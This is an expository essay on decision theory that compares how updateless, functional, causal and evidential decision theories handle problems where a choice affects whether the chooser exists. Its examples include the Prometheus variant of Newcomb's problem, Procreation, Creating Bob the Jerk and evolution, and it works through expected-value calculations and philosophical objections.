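For the updateless calculation, suppose Prometheus predicts a person's choice correctly with probability p, whichever policy the person has, and set the value of never existing at 0. Someone whose policy is to take only Box B is then created with probability p, and someone whose policy is to take both boxes is created with probability 1 − p.

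EU(only B) = p(L + 100)

EU(both) = (1 − p)(L + 200)

| Accuracy p | Only B | Both | Only B is better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9L + 90 | 0.1L + 20 | L is 0 or more |
| 0.6 | 0.6L + 60 | 0.4L + 80 | L is above 100 |
| 0.51 | 0.51L + 51 | 0.49L + 98 | L is above 2,350 |
| 0.5 | 0.5L + 50 | 0.5L + 100 | never |

For any p above one half, a UDT agent takes only Box B when L is greater than (200 − 300p)/(2p − 1). This threshold falls to zero at p = 2/3, where a two-thirds chance of $100 is worth as much as a one-third chance of $200. For smaller p, the value of the life has to make up for the smaller prize, and it is usually large enough to do so. Someone who values their life at 1,000,000 should take only Box B if Prometheus is right more than about 50.0025% of the time.

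The result is different for people whose lives are bad. If L is −1,000 and p is 0.9, the expected value is −810 for taking only Box B and −80 for taking both boxes. A UDT agent with such a life takes both, because Prometheus seldom creates people with that policy.

An FDT agent's choice depends on how Prometheus makes his prediction, as it does with other predictors. The agent takes only Box B if Prometheus works out how the person will reason about the boxes as an adult, but takes both if he just looks for a gene that correlates with taking only Box B. A commenter on HonoreDB's post made the same distinction. A UDT agent that conditions on its policy, as in the formula above, needs to know only how accurate the predictions are.

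### The objection that you already exist

Many readers of the post thought the answer was obvious. They reasoned that they exist, and that taking both boxes wouldn't change that but would only show that Prometheus had made a mistake. A defender of UDT can accept all of this and still claim that people who would take both boxes are less likely to have come into existence, and that this counts against taking both.

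The usual argument for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem is that one-boxers end up rich. One commenter turned this argument around for Prometheus's case. Everyone who takes both boxes exists and has $200, while everyone who takes one exists and has $100, so two-boxers seem to be the winners. Suppose Prometheus starts with 1,000 blueprints of each kind and p is 0.9. He creates 900 one-boxers and 100 two-boxers. The average winnings per living person are still $100 for one-boxers and $200 for two-boxers, but per blueprint they are $90 and $20, and nine times as many one-boxers get to live. Taking both boxes therefore looks better if we count only living people, and taking one looks better if we count everyone Prometheus considered. Newcomb's problem doesn't raise the question of whom to count, because everyone who plays exists whatever they choose.

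The usual reply is that the objection proves too much. Someone who reasons "I already exist, so I may as well take both" should also reason "I can already see the million, so I may as well take both" when Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and "I am already in town, so I may as well not pay" when the driver's money is due. Some objectors accepted the comparison with transparent boxes and said they would take both there too. One of them later changed their mind about the transparent boxes, because people who take one box there more often find it full.

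One could consistently make that change and still take both of Omega's boxes. A person who finds a transparent box empty can wish they had been a different sort of person, and a hitchhiker whom the driver leaves behind dies in the desert. The Prometheus problem has no such person, because anyone the creator decides against never exists. As one commenter put it, only existing people can be rewarded or punished.

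Another commenter made a flawed attempt to build this point into UDT itself. The commenter argued that the agent should add up the utility of all its copies that face the decision, wherever they are. If they all take both boxes, each gets $200 rather than $100, and the copies that Prometheus never made are no worse off, so the commenter concluded that even a UDT agent should take both. But the commenter held the number of copies fixed while varying the policy. In UDT's formula, the probability of each history depends on the policy, so a policy of taking both boxes moves probability from histories that contain the agent to histories that don't. The commenter came to suspect this error, noticing that the same reasoning would recommend taking both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem.

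A supporter of one-boxing objected to updating on one's own existence. Ordinarily, evidence can raise or lower a probability depending on how it turns out, and the possible new probabilities average out to the one we began with. Updating on existence can move the probability only one way, since nobody is around to update on not existing. This explains how agents that update on their existence can all do what looks best to them and still follow a policy that scores badly by the prior, but it doesn't show that any of them has a false belief.

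*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) distinguishes decision theories that condition on the current observation from those that do not. "I exist" is an observation, just as "I am in town" is. Anyone who pays the driver has already declined to condition on being in town, so they need a reason to treat existence differently. The best reason available is that being left to die is clearly bad for the hitchhiker, while it is much less clear that never existing is bad for anyone.

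### A higher price for having been created

Aris Katsaris, a commenter on the post, proposed a harsher version in which Prometheus creates only people who he predicts will choose horrible self-mutilation over a million dollars. Katsaris would take the million. If Prometheus is right 99.99% of the time, about 10,000 people will mutilate themselves for every one who takes the money, but Katsaris already knows which kind he is, and he cares about himself rather than the others.

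Let M be the cost of the mutilation, and suppose that life without it is worth 1,000,000.

EU(mutilation) = 0.9999 × (1,000,000 − M)

EU(money) = 0.0001 × 2,000,000 = 200

If never existing has a value of 0, a UDT agent chooses mutilation whenever M is less than about 999,800. It would give up almost everything that makes its life worth living, and turn down a million dollars, in return for a life it already has.

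A climber who cuts off a trapped arm to survive may be making a trade of the same size, and few would call it irrational. But the climber would die without the cut, while the created agent is in no danger. If the mutilation variant seems much worse than the $100 version, this may be because the smaller loss lets us accept the policy without asking whether having been created is worth a loss. Even under UDT, the agent refuses if the mutilation would make its life worse than never existing.

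Another commenter suggested that people should collectively refuse such creators, to deter them from trying. Whether this works depends on what the creator would do if nobody complied. If he would drop his condition and create people anyway, refusal is the better policy even by UDT's standard, because people would get a whole life without the mutilation. If he would keep the condition, refusal means that hardly anyone gets to live.

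A third version replaces the god with a parent. Suppose your mother had you because she was 99.9% certain that you would support the Boston Celtics. The commenter who raised this case asked whether you must now support them even if you hate the team, and thought the idea of such an obligation insane. UDT doesn't generally imply one, because your mother could be certain without being able to tell which team you would support. If she would have been just as certain about a child who grew up to hate the Celtics, supporters and haters had the same chance of being born, so your choice of team makes no difference to the calculation. Prometheus, by contrast, can tell the two kinds of embryo apart.

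### What the zero stands for

All these results put the value of never existing at 0. Call that value N instead, and a UDT agent takes only Box B when

p(L − N + 100) > (1 − p)(L − N + 200)

Only the gap between L and N matters. At p = 0.51, the agent must value living 2,350 more than never existing. At p = 0.9, it takes one box even if N equals L, because the $100 makes existing slightly better than not existing. An agent that values living and never existing equally refuses the mutilation, since being created would bring it only the loss of M.

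It is not obvious that any number can represent the value of never existing for a person. John Broome has argued that it can never be better for a person to live than never to have lived. If it were better for her, then never living would have been worse for her, but then "there would have been no her for it to be worse for". Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *The Value of Existence*, reply that the conclusion doesn't follow. They treat "better for" as a relation between a person and two states of affairs, which can hold only if all three exist. States of affairs are abstract, so they exist whether or not they come about. A living person can therefore truly say that her life is better for her than never existing. If she had never lived, the relation would not hold because she would not exist, so never existing would not have been worse for her.

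They also offer a test in which a guardian angel who cares only about one person's interests must decide whether that person will exist. The angel would choose a good life over no life, and no life over a miserable one.

This weaker claim is enough for a UDT agent that cares only about itself. The agent does the calculation in front of the boxes, where it exists and can compare its life with histories in which it was never made. It doesn't have to believe that an unmade person suffers a loss. *Glad to be alive* (2023) also defends such comparisons for people who exist.

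Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2015), in *On the social and personal value of existence*, go further, holding that never existing can be worse for someone who never exists. They say we can talk sensibly about the children Nelson would have had with Emma Hamilton if he had survived Trafalgar, and about how good those children's lives would have been. They think Arrhenius and Rabinowicz must accept an odd result. While we are still deciding whether to create someone who would have an awful life, it is better for him not to exist, but this stops being true once we have irrevocably decided not to create him. The criticism has some force, though it matters less for Prometheus's people, since the comparison holds for all of them.

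Both pairs of philosophers hold that a person who never exists has no level of well-being, and they reject the view, which Melinda Roberts has defended, that the level is zero. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve therefore give the 0 in the calculation another meaning. There may be some quality of life that is exactly as good for a person as never existing, which philosophers often call the neutral level. Setting N at 0 then means measuring L from that level.

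In *Comparing existence and non-existence*, Greaves and Cusbert (2021) argue that Broome's metaphysical case against comparing existence with non-existence would also imply that no world is better than any other for any person. Even if they are right, this shows only that the comparison makes sense, and not that a good life is better than never existing.

Nebel (2019), in *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, explores a view on which a bad life is worse for a person than never existing, but a good life is incommensurable with never existing, meaning that it is neither better nor worse, nor equally good. Nebel explains this through conditional desires. I may want a dentist to fill my cavity next week if I am alive then, without wanting it filled if I am dead. Such a desire is satisfied if I live and get the filling, frustrated if I live and don't get it, and cancelled if I die. Nebel argues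 that a rational person prefers cancellation to frustration, other things being equal, but need not prefer satisfaction to cancellation.

Suppose that all you want in the Prometheus problem is to have $200 if you exist. A policy of taking only Box B frustrates that desire whenever Prometheus creates you. A policy of taking both boxes never frustrates it, because it satisfies the desire if he creates you and cancels it if he doesn't. Taking both is therefore better however accurate Prometheus is, even for an agent that has not updated on its existence. This may be the attitude of the people HonoreDB mentions who would hate to stop existing but wouldn't mind never having existed. They have wishes about how their lives should go, but those wishes give them no reason to want to exist. This is different from ranking never existing as equal to living.

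### Wanting the world to contain you

HonoreDB instead scores "the universe higher for having me in it". This is a preference about which world there is, and he can hold it even if never existing would not be worse for him. Arrhenius (2015), in *The Affirmative Answer to the Existential Question and the Person Affecting Restriction*, explains that "better for" needs a person to stand in the relation, but one outcome can be simply better than another whether or not the people concerned exist. A future full of people with excellent lives is clearly better than one full of different people with hellish lives, even if, as Broome thinks, the excellent future is not better for anyone in it than never existing.

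UDT's formula requires a utility for every history, including those without the agent, but the utility can come from any source, so the agent does not strictly need an impersonal preference. Self-interest can supply that utility if Arrhenius and Rabinowicz are right, but not if Broome is. In that case, an agent that takes one box must want the world to contain it, or want something else that its existence would bring about. Nebel gives the example of wanting one's children to flourish, a desire that doesn't depend on being alive. Wanting some work finished that only you would finish is a similar desire.

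A general concern for everyone's welfare doesn't always favour taking one box. One commenter observed that total utilitarians, who want the sum of welfare to be as large as possible, would take one box, while average utilitarians would take both. That is right for the story as HonoreDB tells it, in which Prometheus creates every embryo that pleases him. But suppose instead that he has room for a fixed number of people and replaces each rejected blueprint with somebody who takes only Box B and has an equally good life. Your policy then makes no difference to how many people live. By the total view, taking one box is worth L + 100 in either case. Taking both is worth

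(1 − p)(L + 200) + p(L + 100) = L + 100 + 100(1 − p)

At p = 0.9, taking both boxes is better by 10. An impartial agent takes both, because someone else would have been just as happy in its place. An agent would take one box here only if it cared that it, rather than someone else, exists.

Broome's own approach to population ethics has a similar effect, because it holds that adding a person makes the world better only if that person's well-being is above a critical level. Suppose the critical level is 2,000, on the same scale as L, and the agent's life is worth 1,000. At p = 0.9, taking only Box B comes to 0.9 × (1,100 − 2,000) = −810, and taking both boxes comes to 0.1 × (1,200 − 2,000) = −80. The agent therefore takes both, even though its life is worth living by its own standards.

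None of these preferences moves a CDT or EDT agent, because the world already contains it.

### Creating Bob the Jerk

A variant from June 2012, known as Creating Bob the Jerk, puts the agent in the creator's position. You exist, and Omega gives you a machine that can create Bob, a jerk who would make your life worse. But in other possible worlds, Bob exists first and has a machine that can create you, and he uses it only if you would have created him. Should you create Bob?

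Let Y be the value of your life without Bob and X the amount by which he lowers it. A CDT or EDT agent that doesn't care about Bob compares Y − X with Y and leaves the machine off, however small X is. If it does care about him, the good he would get from living is an ordinary reason to create him. For UDT, let q be the prior probability of the worlds where you come first, and 1 − q that of the worlds where Bob does. If your policy is to create him, you live alongside him in both kinds of world, whereas if your policy is to refuse, you live without him in the worlds where you come first and never exist in the worlds where he does.

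EU(create) = Y − X

EU(refuse) = qY + (1 − q) × 0 = qY

Creating Bob is better when X is less than (1 − q)Y. If worlds where you come first and worlds where Bob does are equally likely, he must reduce the value of your life by less than half. If your worlds are nine times as likely as his, the limit is a tenth. If they are a thousand times as likely, the limit is about a thousandth, and a jerk will reduce the value of your life by more than that.

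Some people think Bob's worlds must be much less likely than yours, assuming simpler descriptions get higher prior probabilities. Bob is by definition someone who would create you in particular, so a full description of him has to include a description of you and then add more. The machine weakens this argument. If Omega hands Bob a machine that makes you, Bob himself need not contain your description, just as you need not contain his. It is also unclear how much like Bob someone must be to count, and a loose definition would include many possible people.

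We can avoid these difficulties by letting a coin settle who comes first. Prometheus draws up plans for you and for Bob, tosses a coin, and creates you because it lands heads. On tails, he would have created Bob and let Bob decide about you. This fixes q at 1/2. The example also works without Bob, since Prometheus could tell you that on tails he would have created you only if he expected you to give him $100 on heads, and then ask for the $100. Paying is worth ½(L − 100) + ½L = L − 50, and refusing is worth ½L, so a UDT agent pays if its life is worth more than $100. This is the bargain in *Counterfactual Mugging*, with existence replacing the $10,000 prize.

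Bob's case is harder for UDT than the original Prometheus problem. If Prometheus never errs, nobody who would take both boxes exists, so nobody loses by having the policy of taking one. With Bob, people who refuse do exist whenever the coin lands heads, and they live better than people who create him. In Demski's terms the case is mixed-upside, and the answer depends on a prior that you have good reason to think is out of date.

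In another version, Bob is only annoying, and he finds you equally annoying. Each of you would rather live alone, but would rather live with the other than never exist. You are then in something like a prisoner's dilemma, except that you and Bob choose in different possible worlds. If living together costs each of you less than half the value of your life, you both have a higher expected value under a shared policy of creating each other than under one of refusing.

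An objection to the original version, without the coin, introduces Anti-Bob, who creates you only if you would not create Bob. If merely possible people can give you reasons, he gives you a reason to leave the machine off. Suppose your worlds, Bob's and Anti-Bob's each have a prior probability of one third, and Anti-Bob does you no harm once he has made you. Creating Bob is then worth two thirds of (Y − X) and refusing is worth two thirds of Y, so you should refuse for any positive X. If the three probabilities are instead 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, creating Bob is worth 0.8(Y − X) and refusing is worth 0.6Y, so you should create Bob only if X is less than a quarter of Y.

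Anti-Bob may be even less likely than Bob, since he has to take an interest in how you would treat a third person, but that is a guess about the prior that nothing in the story supports. The coin-toss version avoids the objection only because it specifies what Prometheus would have done on tails. The same objection applies to the two-box problem. A rival god who creates only people who would take both boxes on hearing Omega's story would cancel out Prometheus's influence on the choice if the prior gave the two gods equal weight, and a UDT agent can't dismiss the rival merely because Omega has told it that Prometheus made it.

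## Parents and ancestors who faced the same choice

Ordinary parents also decide whether somebody will exist, and their child may later face the same decision. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* describes such a case, called Procreation. A woman is deciding whether to have children, and she is certain that they would make her miserable. She also has reason to believe that her father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT, as she does. She reasons that if FDT recommended staying childless to everyone in her position, her father would probably have had no children, and she would not exist. She would rather live miserably than never have existed, so she has children.

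A CDT agent in her place stays childless and happy, because nothing she does now can affect her father. An EDT agent does the same, because she is already certain that he had a child. Schwarz concludes that FDT agents have a much worse life here than CDT agents. He allows that a decision rule deserves credit for the effects of an agent's dispositions, as when blackmailers leave someone alone because she is known to refuse. But the daughter's dispositions had no effect on her father, who made his choice without a forecast of hers.

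### A miserable life at 99 per cent

In *Defending Functional Decision Theory*, Heighn values the daughter's life without children at 1,000,000, her life with them at 100,000, and never existing at 0. Heighn also assumes a 0.99 chance that her father chose whatever FDT recommends.

EU(children) = 0.99 × 100,000 = 99,000

EU(no children) = 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

The FDT agent therefore has children. A UDT agent calculates the same totals if its prior probability that father and daughter follow the same policy is 0.99. The CDT agent takes her existence for granted, compares 100,000 with 1,000,000, and has no children.

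Heighn says that the CDT agent ends up with 990,000 more than the FDT agent, but this appears to be a slip, since his own figures give a difference of 1,000,000 − 99,000 = 901,000. Even that figure compares a life the CDT agent is sure to get with one the FDT agent has only a 99% chance of getting. If both daughters exist, the gap is 900,000.

With Heighn's values for the two lives, the FDT agent has children only if her father is very likely to have chosen as she does. If p is the probability that he did, 100,000p must be more than 1,000,000(1 − p), so p must be above 10/11, or about 91%. Schwarz requires only "a significant probability" that she would not have existed. If p is 90%, the FDT agent stays childless too.

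Some of Schwarz's readers thought that the story could not be true. If children make people in this family miserable, it is unclear why the father had one. Perhaps he also had an FDT father, but the first member of the family didn't owe his existence to anyone's following FDT. That first member had no reason to have children, so the line should have ended with him. One commenter inferred that no FDT agent could ever face the problem. Another thought that the father's choice must have differed from the daughter's, since his existence did not depend on it.

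Schwarz replied that the daughter only has reason to believe the two choices were the same. This answers the objection if nobody in the family can tell whether they are the founder, because the founder then reasons as all the others do. Suppose each of them assigns probability f to being the founder, who exists whatever FDT recommends. Having children is worth 100,000 and staying childless is worth 1,000,000f, so they have children whenever f is below 0.1. A family of FDT agents who are each more than 90% sure that they are not the founder could therefore be miserable for generations.

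### Which daughters to compare

Heighn mainly objects that Procreation gives FDT and CDT agents different problems. If the FDT agent's decision procedure had recommended staying childless, she would probably not exist, whereas the CDT agent would exist in any case. He thinks people in the story do worse simply because they follow FDT. In his revised version, Procreation*, the father followed the same decision procedure as his daughter, whatever it is. FDT agents then have children and live miserably, while CDT agents almost never exist, because their would-be fathers stayed childless.

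He also suggests a mirror image of the original, in which the father follows CDT. He says FDT daughters would then live happily, while CDT daughters would almost certainly not exist. This can't be right, because a CDT father usually has no child, whichever rule the child would have followed. The table shows all four combinations, assuming that fathers do what their rule recommends 99% of the time.

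| | Daughter follows FDT | Daughter follows CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Father follows FDT (usually has a child) | 99,000 | 990,000 |
| Father follows CDT (usually has none) | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The two daughters in each row have the same father, the same chance of being born and the same options. If the father follows FDT, the daughter does better by following CDT. If he follows CDT, her rule makes no difference, because an FDT agent also stays childless when her father's choice didn't depend on FDT. Schwarz compares the two daughters of an FDT father, so only the daughter's rule changes. Heighn's Procreation* changes the father's rule too, comparing the FDT daughter of an FDT father (99,000) with the CDT daughter of a CDT father (10,000).

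The weight each comparison deserves depends partly on how often children share their parents' decision rule. Suppose half of all fathers follow each rule, and a daughter shares her father's rule with probability s.

EU(FDT daughter) = 99,000s + 10,000(1 − s)

EU(CDT daughter) = 10,000s + 990,000(1 − s)

FDT daughters do better on average than CDT daughters only if s is above about 92%. At lower values, CDT daughters do better on average, since enough of them have FDT fathers and exist because those fathers followed FDT.

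A commenter on Heighn's post raised the familiar objection that the agent in Procreation* already exists. The commenter argued that to say FDT wins there, one has to care about how many possible histories one exists in, which is arguably a matter of preference. Heighn answered that if he exists and always decides as his father did, he will have children, so he is not a CDT agent. His decision procedure runs first in his father, and runs again in him only if it led his father to have a child. He added that if we take his existence as given, there is hardly a decision left to make.

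That answer works if father and child never differ. But at Heighn's figure of 0.99, one CDT agent in a hundred is born, and she has a real choice with 900,000 at stake. The commenter is also right that preferences matter. If we give never existing a value N instead of 0, the FDT agent has children only when N is below about 90,800. An agent who values never existing almost as much as the miserable life should therefore stay childless, even by the updateless calculation.

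### When a problem is fair to a rule

One can always invent a problem that rewards a bad rule. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", whose followers pick whichever act comes first in the alphabet, and a predictor who makes only those people rich. They call a problem unfair if it rewards or punishes agents for how they reach a decision, but they consider it fair to reward agents for what they are predicted to do. By their standard, Newcomb's problem is fair because anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box.

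Procreation seems to pass this test. The FDT father has a child without regard to the rule she will follow, so nobody is punishing her for following FDT. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who posts on LessWrong as omnizoid, says that she could do better by following CDT. Heighn answers that following CDT was not one of her options, since she was only choosing whether to have children. But staying childless was an option, and if she had taken it she would have had the 1,000,000. Heighn is still partly right. FDT could not have made its followers better off by recommending childlessness to all of them, because most of them would not have been born, but the daughter is not choosing for her whole family.

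Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim for FDT to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in the problem at hand. Schwarz asks what kind of dependence they mean. If it is evidential, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it is causal, Newcomb's problem is itself unfair, since the outcome depends on the contents of a box that the agent can't affect. He sees no neutral meaning of "fair" under which FDT always does best. Elsewhere, Schwarz describes a demon who gives the million to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. He doesn't see why this demon should count as less fair than Newcomb's, since both reward a disposition. The words "at hand" exclude Schwarz's demon, who responds to behaviour in a different problem, but that restriction needs a defence.

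Critics of FDT sometimes use unfair examples. One of omnizoid's is a demon who pays a billion dollars to everyone who follows CDT or EDT. A commenter asked how the demon would know which theory someone follows. If he watched what people did in a version of Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent who had heard about him would take both boxes, because a billion is more than a million. The example works only if the demon reads people's theories directly, which would make it unfair to FDT.

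### Designing an agent and advising one

Heighn holds that "what should I do here?" and "what kind of agent should I want to be?" are the same question, because the only way to do something is to have a decision procedure that does it. omnizoid regards this as the central disagreement and replies with a case in which a predictor creates only people who will later cut off their own legs. As in the mutilation version of the Prometheus problem, nobody who already exists gains anything by complying.

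In the hitchhiker's case the two questions have different answers, as FDT's supporters expect. An engineer who could build only one agent would build one that pays, because the driver examines that agent. In Procreation, however, an engineer who builds only the daughter, and wants her to have the best life she can, will give her CDT, since her father has already made his choice. Anyone who advises her after she is born will also tell her to stay childless. FDT has the advantage only if the engineer must install a single rule in the whole family and counts each daughter's chance of being born. So even if designing an agent is the right way to think about decision theory, we still have to ask how many agents the design covers.

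Yudkowsky and Soares say that learning that a beloved daughter follows FDT would be great news, because FDT agents get more of what they want. But in Procreation, a loving FDT father should hope that his daughter does not follow it. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill says that the rule you should want for your child depends on what her world is like and what you know about it. If she might carry a gene for cancer, you should hope to learn that she follows EDT, because people who avoid the symptoms are less likely to have the gene. If you know that she doesn't carry it, you should hope that she follows CDT and enjoys herself. MacAskill adds that a sensible designer would give a human being rough habits instead of any of these rules, because no brain could do the calculations.

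A commenter on Schwarz's post compared thought experiments to the small automatic tests programmers run on their code. Each test runs a decision theory on a fully specified problem and records its score. The commenter believed only FDT would pass them all. Schwarz replied that somebody still has to decide what counts as passing. Anyone who wrote Procreation as a program would at least have to specify where the father's rule comes from, but that would not settle whether to average the score over the daughters who are born or over all those who might have been.

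### Evolution as a creator

HonoreDB's story about Prometheus sets up an argument about real people, which he makes in the second half of *You're in Newcomb's Box*. He says that we owe our existence to natural selection, which he nicknames Azathoth after a mindless god in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. Selection favours whatever leads to more descendants. If Newcomb's box holds a million because you are going to leave the other box, then by the same reasoning you exist because you are going to have many children. He concludes that anyone who takes one box, or pays the driver in the desert, should try to have as many descendants as possible.

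This would often be harmless, but HonoreDB points out that cheating, rape and murder can also spread a person's genes. He finds the conclusion repugnant and asks his readers to refute it. In the meantime, he proposes a compromise in which people who don't think never having existed is infinitely bad weigh a lower chance of having existed against everything else they care about. They would make some sacrifices to spread their genes, but wouldn't put that goal above all others.

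To work out how large the sacrifices would be, suppose your life is worth 1,000,000 and having children you don't want would lower that value by c. Let m be the prior probability that your parents' choice about having a child matched yours.

EU(children) = m(1,000,000 − c)

EU(no children) = (1 − m) × 1,000,000

| Chance m that your parents' choice matched yours | Largest cost c that a UDT agent accepts |
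|---|---|
| 0.95 | about 947,000 |
| 0.6 | about 333,000 |
| 0.51 | about 39,000 |
| 0.5 | 0 |

If m is 0.95, the agent would give up nearly everything that makes its life good, but if m is 0.5, it can ignore the argument. Most of the debate on LessWrong was in effect about the value of m and whether a match between parents and children is the right kind of link.

HonoreDB foresaw the objection that modern life is too unlike our ancestors' lives for our choices to tell us anything about theirs. He replied that our parents are ancestors too, and that we would almost certainly not exist if they had not been genetically inclined to have children. He also said it doesn't matter whether the creator has a mind. If Omega said that a law of physics put the money in the boxes, the people who took one box would still end up rich.

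### The smoking lesion

A commenter replied that the evolution problem has the same structure as the smoking lesion, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms published in 1980. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, some people have an arterial lesion that makes them love smoking. It also gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer, which only 1% of other people get. Smoking itself is harmless. The agent can't observe whether they have the lesion. Smoking is worth 1,000 to them, and avoiding cancer is worth 1,000,000.

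The evidential calculation also depends on how strongly smoking correlates with the lesion. If 90% of smokers and 10% of abstainers have the lesion, the chance of cancer is 89.2% for smokers and 10.8% for abstainers.

EU(smoke) = 0.108 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 109,000

EU(abstain) = 0.892 × 1,000,000 = 892,000

An EDT agent who knows only these figures abstains, while CDT and FDT agents smoke, just as they do when a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer.

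Yudkowsky and Soares use a test from Yudkowsky's earlier work to show that this problem differs from Newcomb's. They ask whether a CDT agent would commit to taking only one box if she could do so before the predictor forecasts her choice, and whether she would commit to never smoking if she could do so before the cancer spreads. She would make the first commitment because it causes the predictor to fill the box, but she would refuse the second because it does nothing for her health.

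We can apply the same test to creators by imagining a soul that could make binding promises before its birth. If Prometheus is the creator, promising to take only Box B would raise the soul's chance of being born, because he predicts what each person will do. Evolution is more like the lesion by this test, since promising to have many children would not help the soul be born when its ancestors would have had the same number of children anyway.

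The commenter who proposed the comparison matched smoking to living by one's values against one's instincts, and the lesion to genes that incline people to live that way and so make their bearers less likely to be born. If the match holds, any theory that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion problem could also handle the Azathoth problem.

Another reader disagreed, arguing that the lesion affects an urge, so once you have felt the urge, your decision gives you no further evidence of the lesion. Newcomb's predictor, however, responds to your final decision, and whether your genes get passed on also depends on that decision. Someone pointed out in reply that your decision affects only whether you pass your genes on, not whether you inherited them.

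A third commenter tried to restore the link through a gene, G, that affects how people decide about having children. If G led people to decide against it, your ancestors who had G would have had no children, and you would not exist. So perhaps your decision settles what G does in all its carriers, past and present. The reply was that if a living carrier decides against children, G evidently didn't stop the carrier's ancestors from having them. That reply is fair for someone who updates on their own existence, but a UDT agent doesn't, so she needs to know how G works. If G gives people an urge but doesn't affect their reasoning, the urge is an input to the policy, and choosing a different policy doesn't change who has the gene. If G shapes the reasoning, the policy is evidence about G, and a UDT agent who conditions on her policy has to take that evidence into account.

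This second kind of link may be weak, because our ancestors never considered HonoreDB's argument and people who decide by an explicit theory may no longer be deciding as their genes incline them to. One reader described a planet where the argument would succeed. Conditions there stay the same for an immense number of generations, and a periodic catastrophe destroys everything except spores, so nobody can leave records or develop technology. Every generation would therefore consider the same question with the same information. Another commenter doubted that updateless reasoning matters for most human decisions, including whether to have children, because people's reasoning is probably too loosely correlated. The commenter called this an intuition and did not know how to calculate the correlation. Someone replied that correlations between ordinary people seem quite high.

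### What your parents' choice already tells you

HonoreDB supported his case with an example in which the predictor uses no foresight. Omega finds the past player who most resembles you and fills the box only if that player took one box. A commenter calculated that if you would match that player 95% of the time, taking one box and taking both each have the same expected value as they would with a predictor who studies you directly and is right 95% of the time.

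The commenter then replaced the past player with your parents and let taking one box stand for having a child. You still have a 95% chance of choosing as they did. Since you exist, they must have had a child.

P(they had a child | you exist, you have children) = 1

P(they had a child | you exist, you have none) = 1

In terms of the boxes, the million is certainly there, and you can have either 1,000,000 or 1,001,000. Most people will do as their parents did, but the 5% who choose differently lose nothing.

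HonoreDB gave the usual reply, that the same logic favours taking both boxes when they are transparent. He is right, but CDT and EDT agents accept that result, so they can dismiss Azathoth too. One-boxers who use UDT can't do this, so they have to show that m is close to one half or that their policy was never evidence about their parents.

One reader took a middle position, that you "control" the past only in the sense that you are uncertain about it and know that it correlates with your choice. As you learn more about what happened, your choice is weaker evidence about it, and you may find that you never had any control. The reader compared this to voting, where your decision to vote is evidence about how many others will, but only until you take into account everything else you know about them. This describes an agent that updates, and it explains why the argument from evolution can seem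 stronger to people who haven't yet thought about what they know of their own parents.

Azathoth is therefore easier for EDT than the smoking lesion, where the agent doesn't yet know whether she has cancer.

Ellery Eells's "tickle defence" holds that even in the smoking lesion, an EDT agent may smoke if she knows her own inclinations. Suppose the lesion promotes smoking only by producing a craving. She feels the craving, and 90% of people who feel it have the lesion, whether or not they give in. Her risk of cancer is then 89.2% either way, so smoking is worth 109,000 and abstaining 108,000. Similarly, someone who already knows how much she wants children learns nothing more about her genes by deciding whether to have them. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the defence works for the smoking lesion but say that EDT fails for similar reasons in other cases where the defence doesn't help. Schwarz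 thinks they are too quick to count the medical cases against EDT, since Arif Ahmed and Huw Price have argued that such cases would have to be highly unusual.

### Between a symptom and a prediction

FDT agents treat lesions and predictors differently, but MacAskill argues that no sharp line separates the two. Suppose a physical condition, S, tends to make people take one box and also causes money to appear in the opaque box. S is like the lesion, so an FDT agent takes both boxes. Now suppose S works through another person, who checks you for S and puts the money in if she finds it. MacAskill assumes that FDT's supporters would now take one box, because somebody is making a prediction. He asks why it should matter that the cause passes through a person, and how much she would have to understand about what she was doing. He also imagines a series of cases in which S becomes slightly more complex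 and more mind-like each time. At some point FDT's recommendation must change from two boxes to one, and he finds it implausible that a tiny physical difference could do this.

Heighn replies that subjunctive dependence matters, not whether a person is involved. Someone who only checks for S is not computing the agent's decision function, so an FDT agent takes both boxes in either case. omnizoid objects that the person looks at the agent's brain and pays only if it is likely to produce one-boxing, so her forecast does depend on the agent's algorithm. A commenter drew a causal diagram to show why the forecast need not depend on it. In the diagram, S affects both the forecast and how the agent decides, but no arrow runs from how the agent decides to the forecast. If the person also examined how the agent decides, there would be such a link, and the case would no longer be MacAskill's.

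This settles MacAskill's first example, but his gradual series is harder to answer. Heighn says that small differences often change what one should do. If a predictor's accuracy falls from just above the break-even point to just below it, two-boxing becomes the better choice. But the two acts are worth almost the same near that point, so it matters little which side the accuracy falls on. In MacAskill's series, the accuracy can stay at 99% throughout. Under FDT, one-boxing is still worth 1,000 less than two-boxing while S counts as a mere symptom, and 979,000 more once S counts as computing the agent's function.

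FDT's supporters could avoid the jump by treating dependence as a matter of degree. Yudkowsky and Soares already say that an imperfect model of the agent weakens the link without removing it. Suppose the forecast has a chance d of coming from a correct computation of the agent's function, and otherwise comes from something unrelated. One-boxing then gains 1,000,000d − 1,000, which rises smoothly with d and passes zero when d is 0.001. Each small physical difference in MacAskill's series would change d only slightly, so none would matter much by itself.

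Parents and children fall somewhere along such a series. The father in Procreation follows FDT in the same situation as his daughter, so if any parent computes the same function as his child, he does. An ancestor who had children without thinking about whether to do so does not. Most real parents are somewhere in between, because they thought about money, freedom and how much they liked children, much as their own children do later. If there is a chance d that an FDT agent's parents made a choice that depended on the function she is now computing, and her life is worth 1,000,000, she should accept a loss of up to 1,000,000d to have children she doesn't want, assuming her parents would have had her anyway if their choice didn't depend on it. The limit is 10,000 if d is 1%, and 900,000 if it is 90%. Yudkowsky and Soares leave open how an agent should identify this kind of dependence, so she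 can't yet work out which figure applies to her.

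## The absent-minded driver: a choice that decides whether you choose again

In the cases so far, a prediction or an ancestor's decision determined whether the agent would exist to choose. A choice can also determine whether the same person has to choose again later. If the person can't tell the two moments apart, the probability that they are at the later one depends on how they tend to choose.

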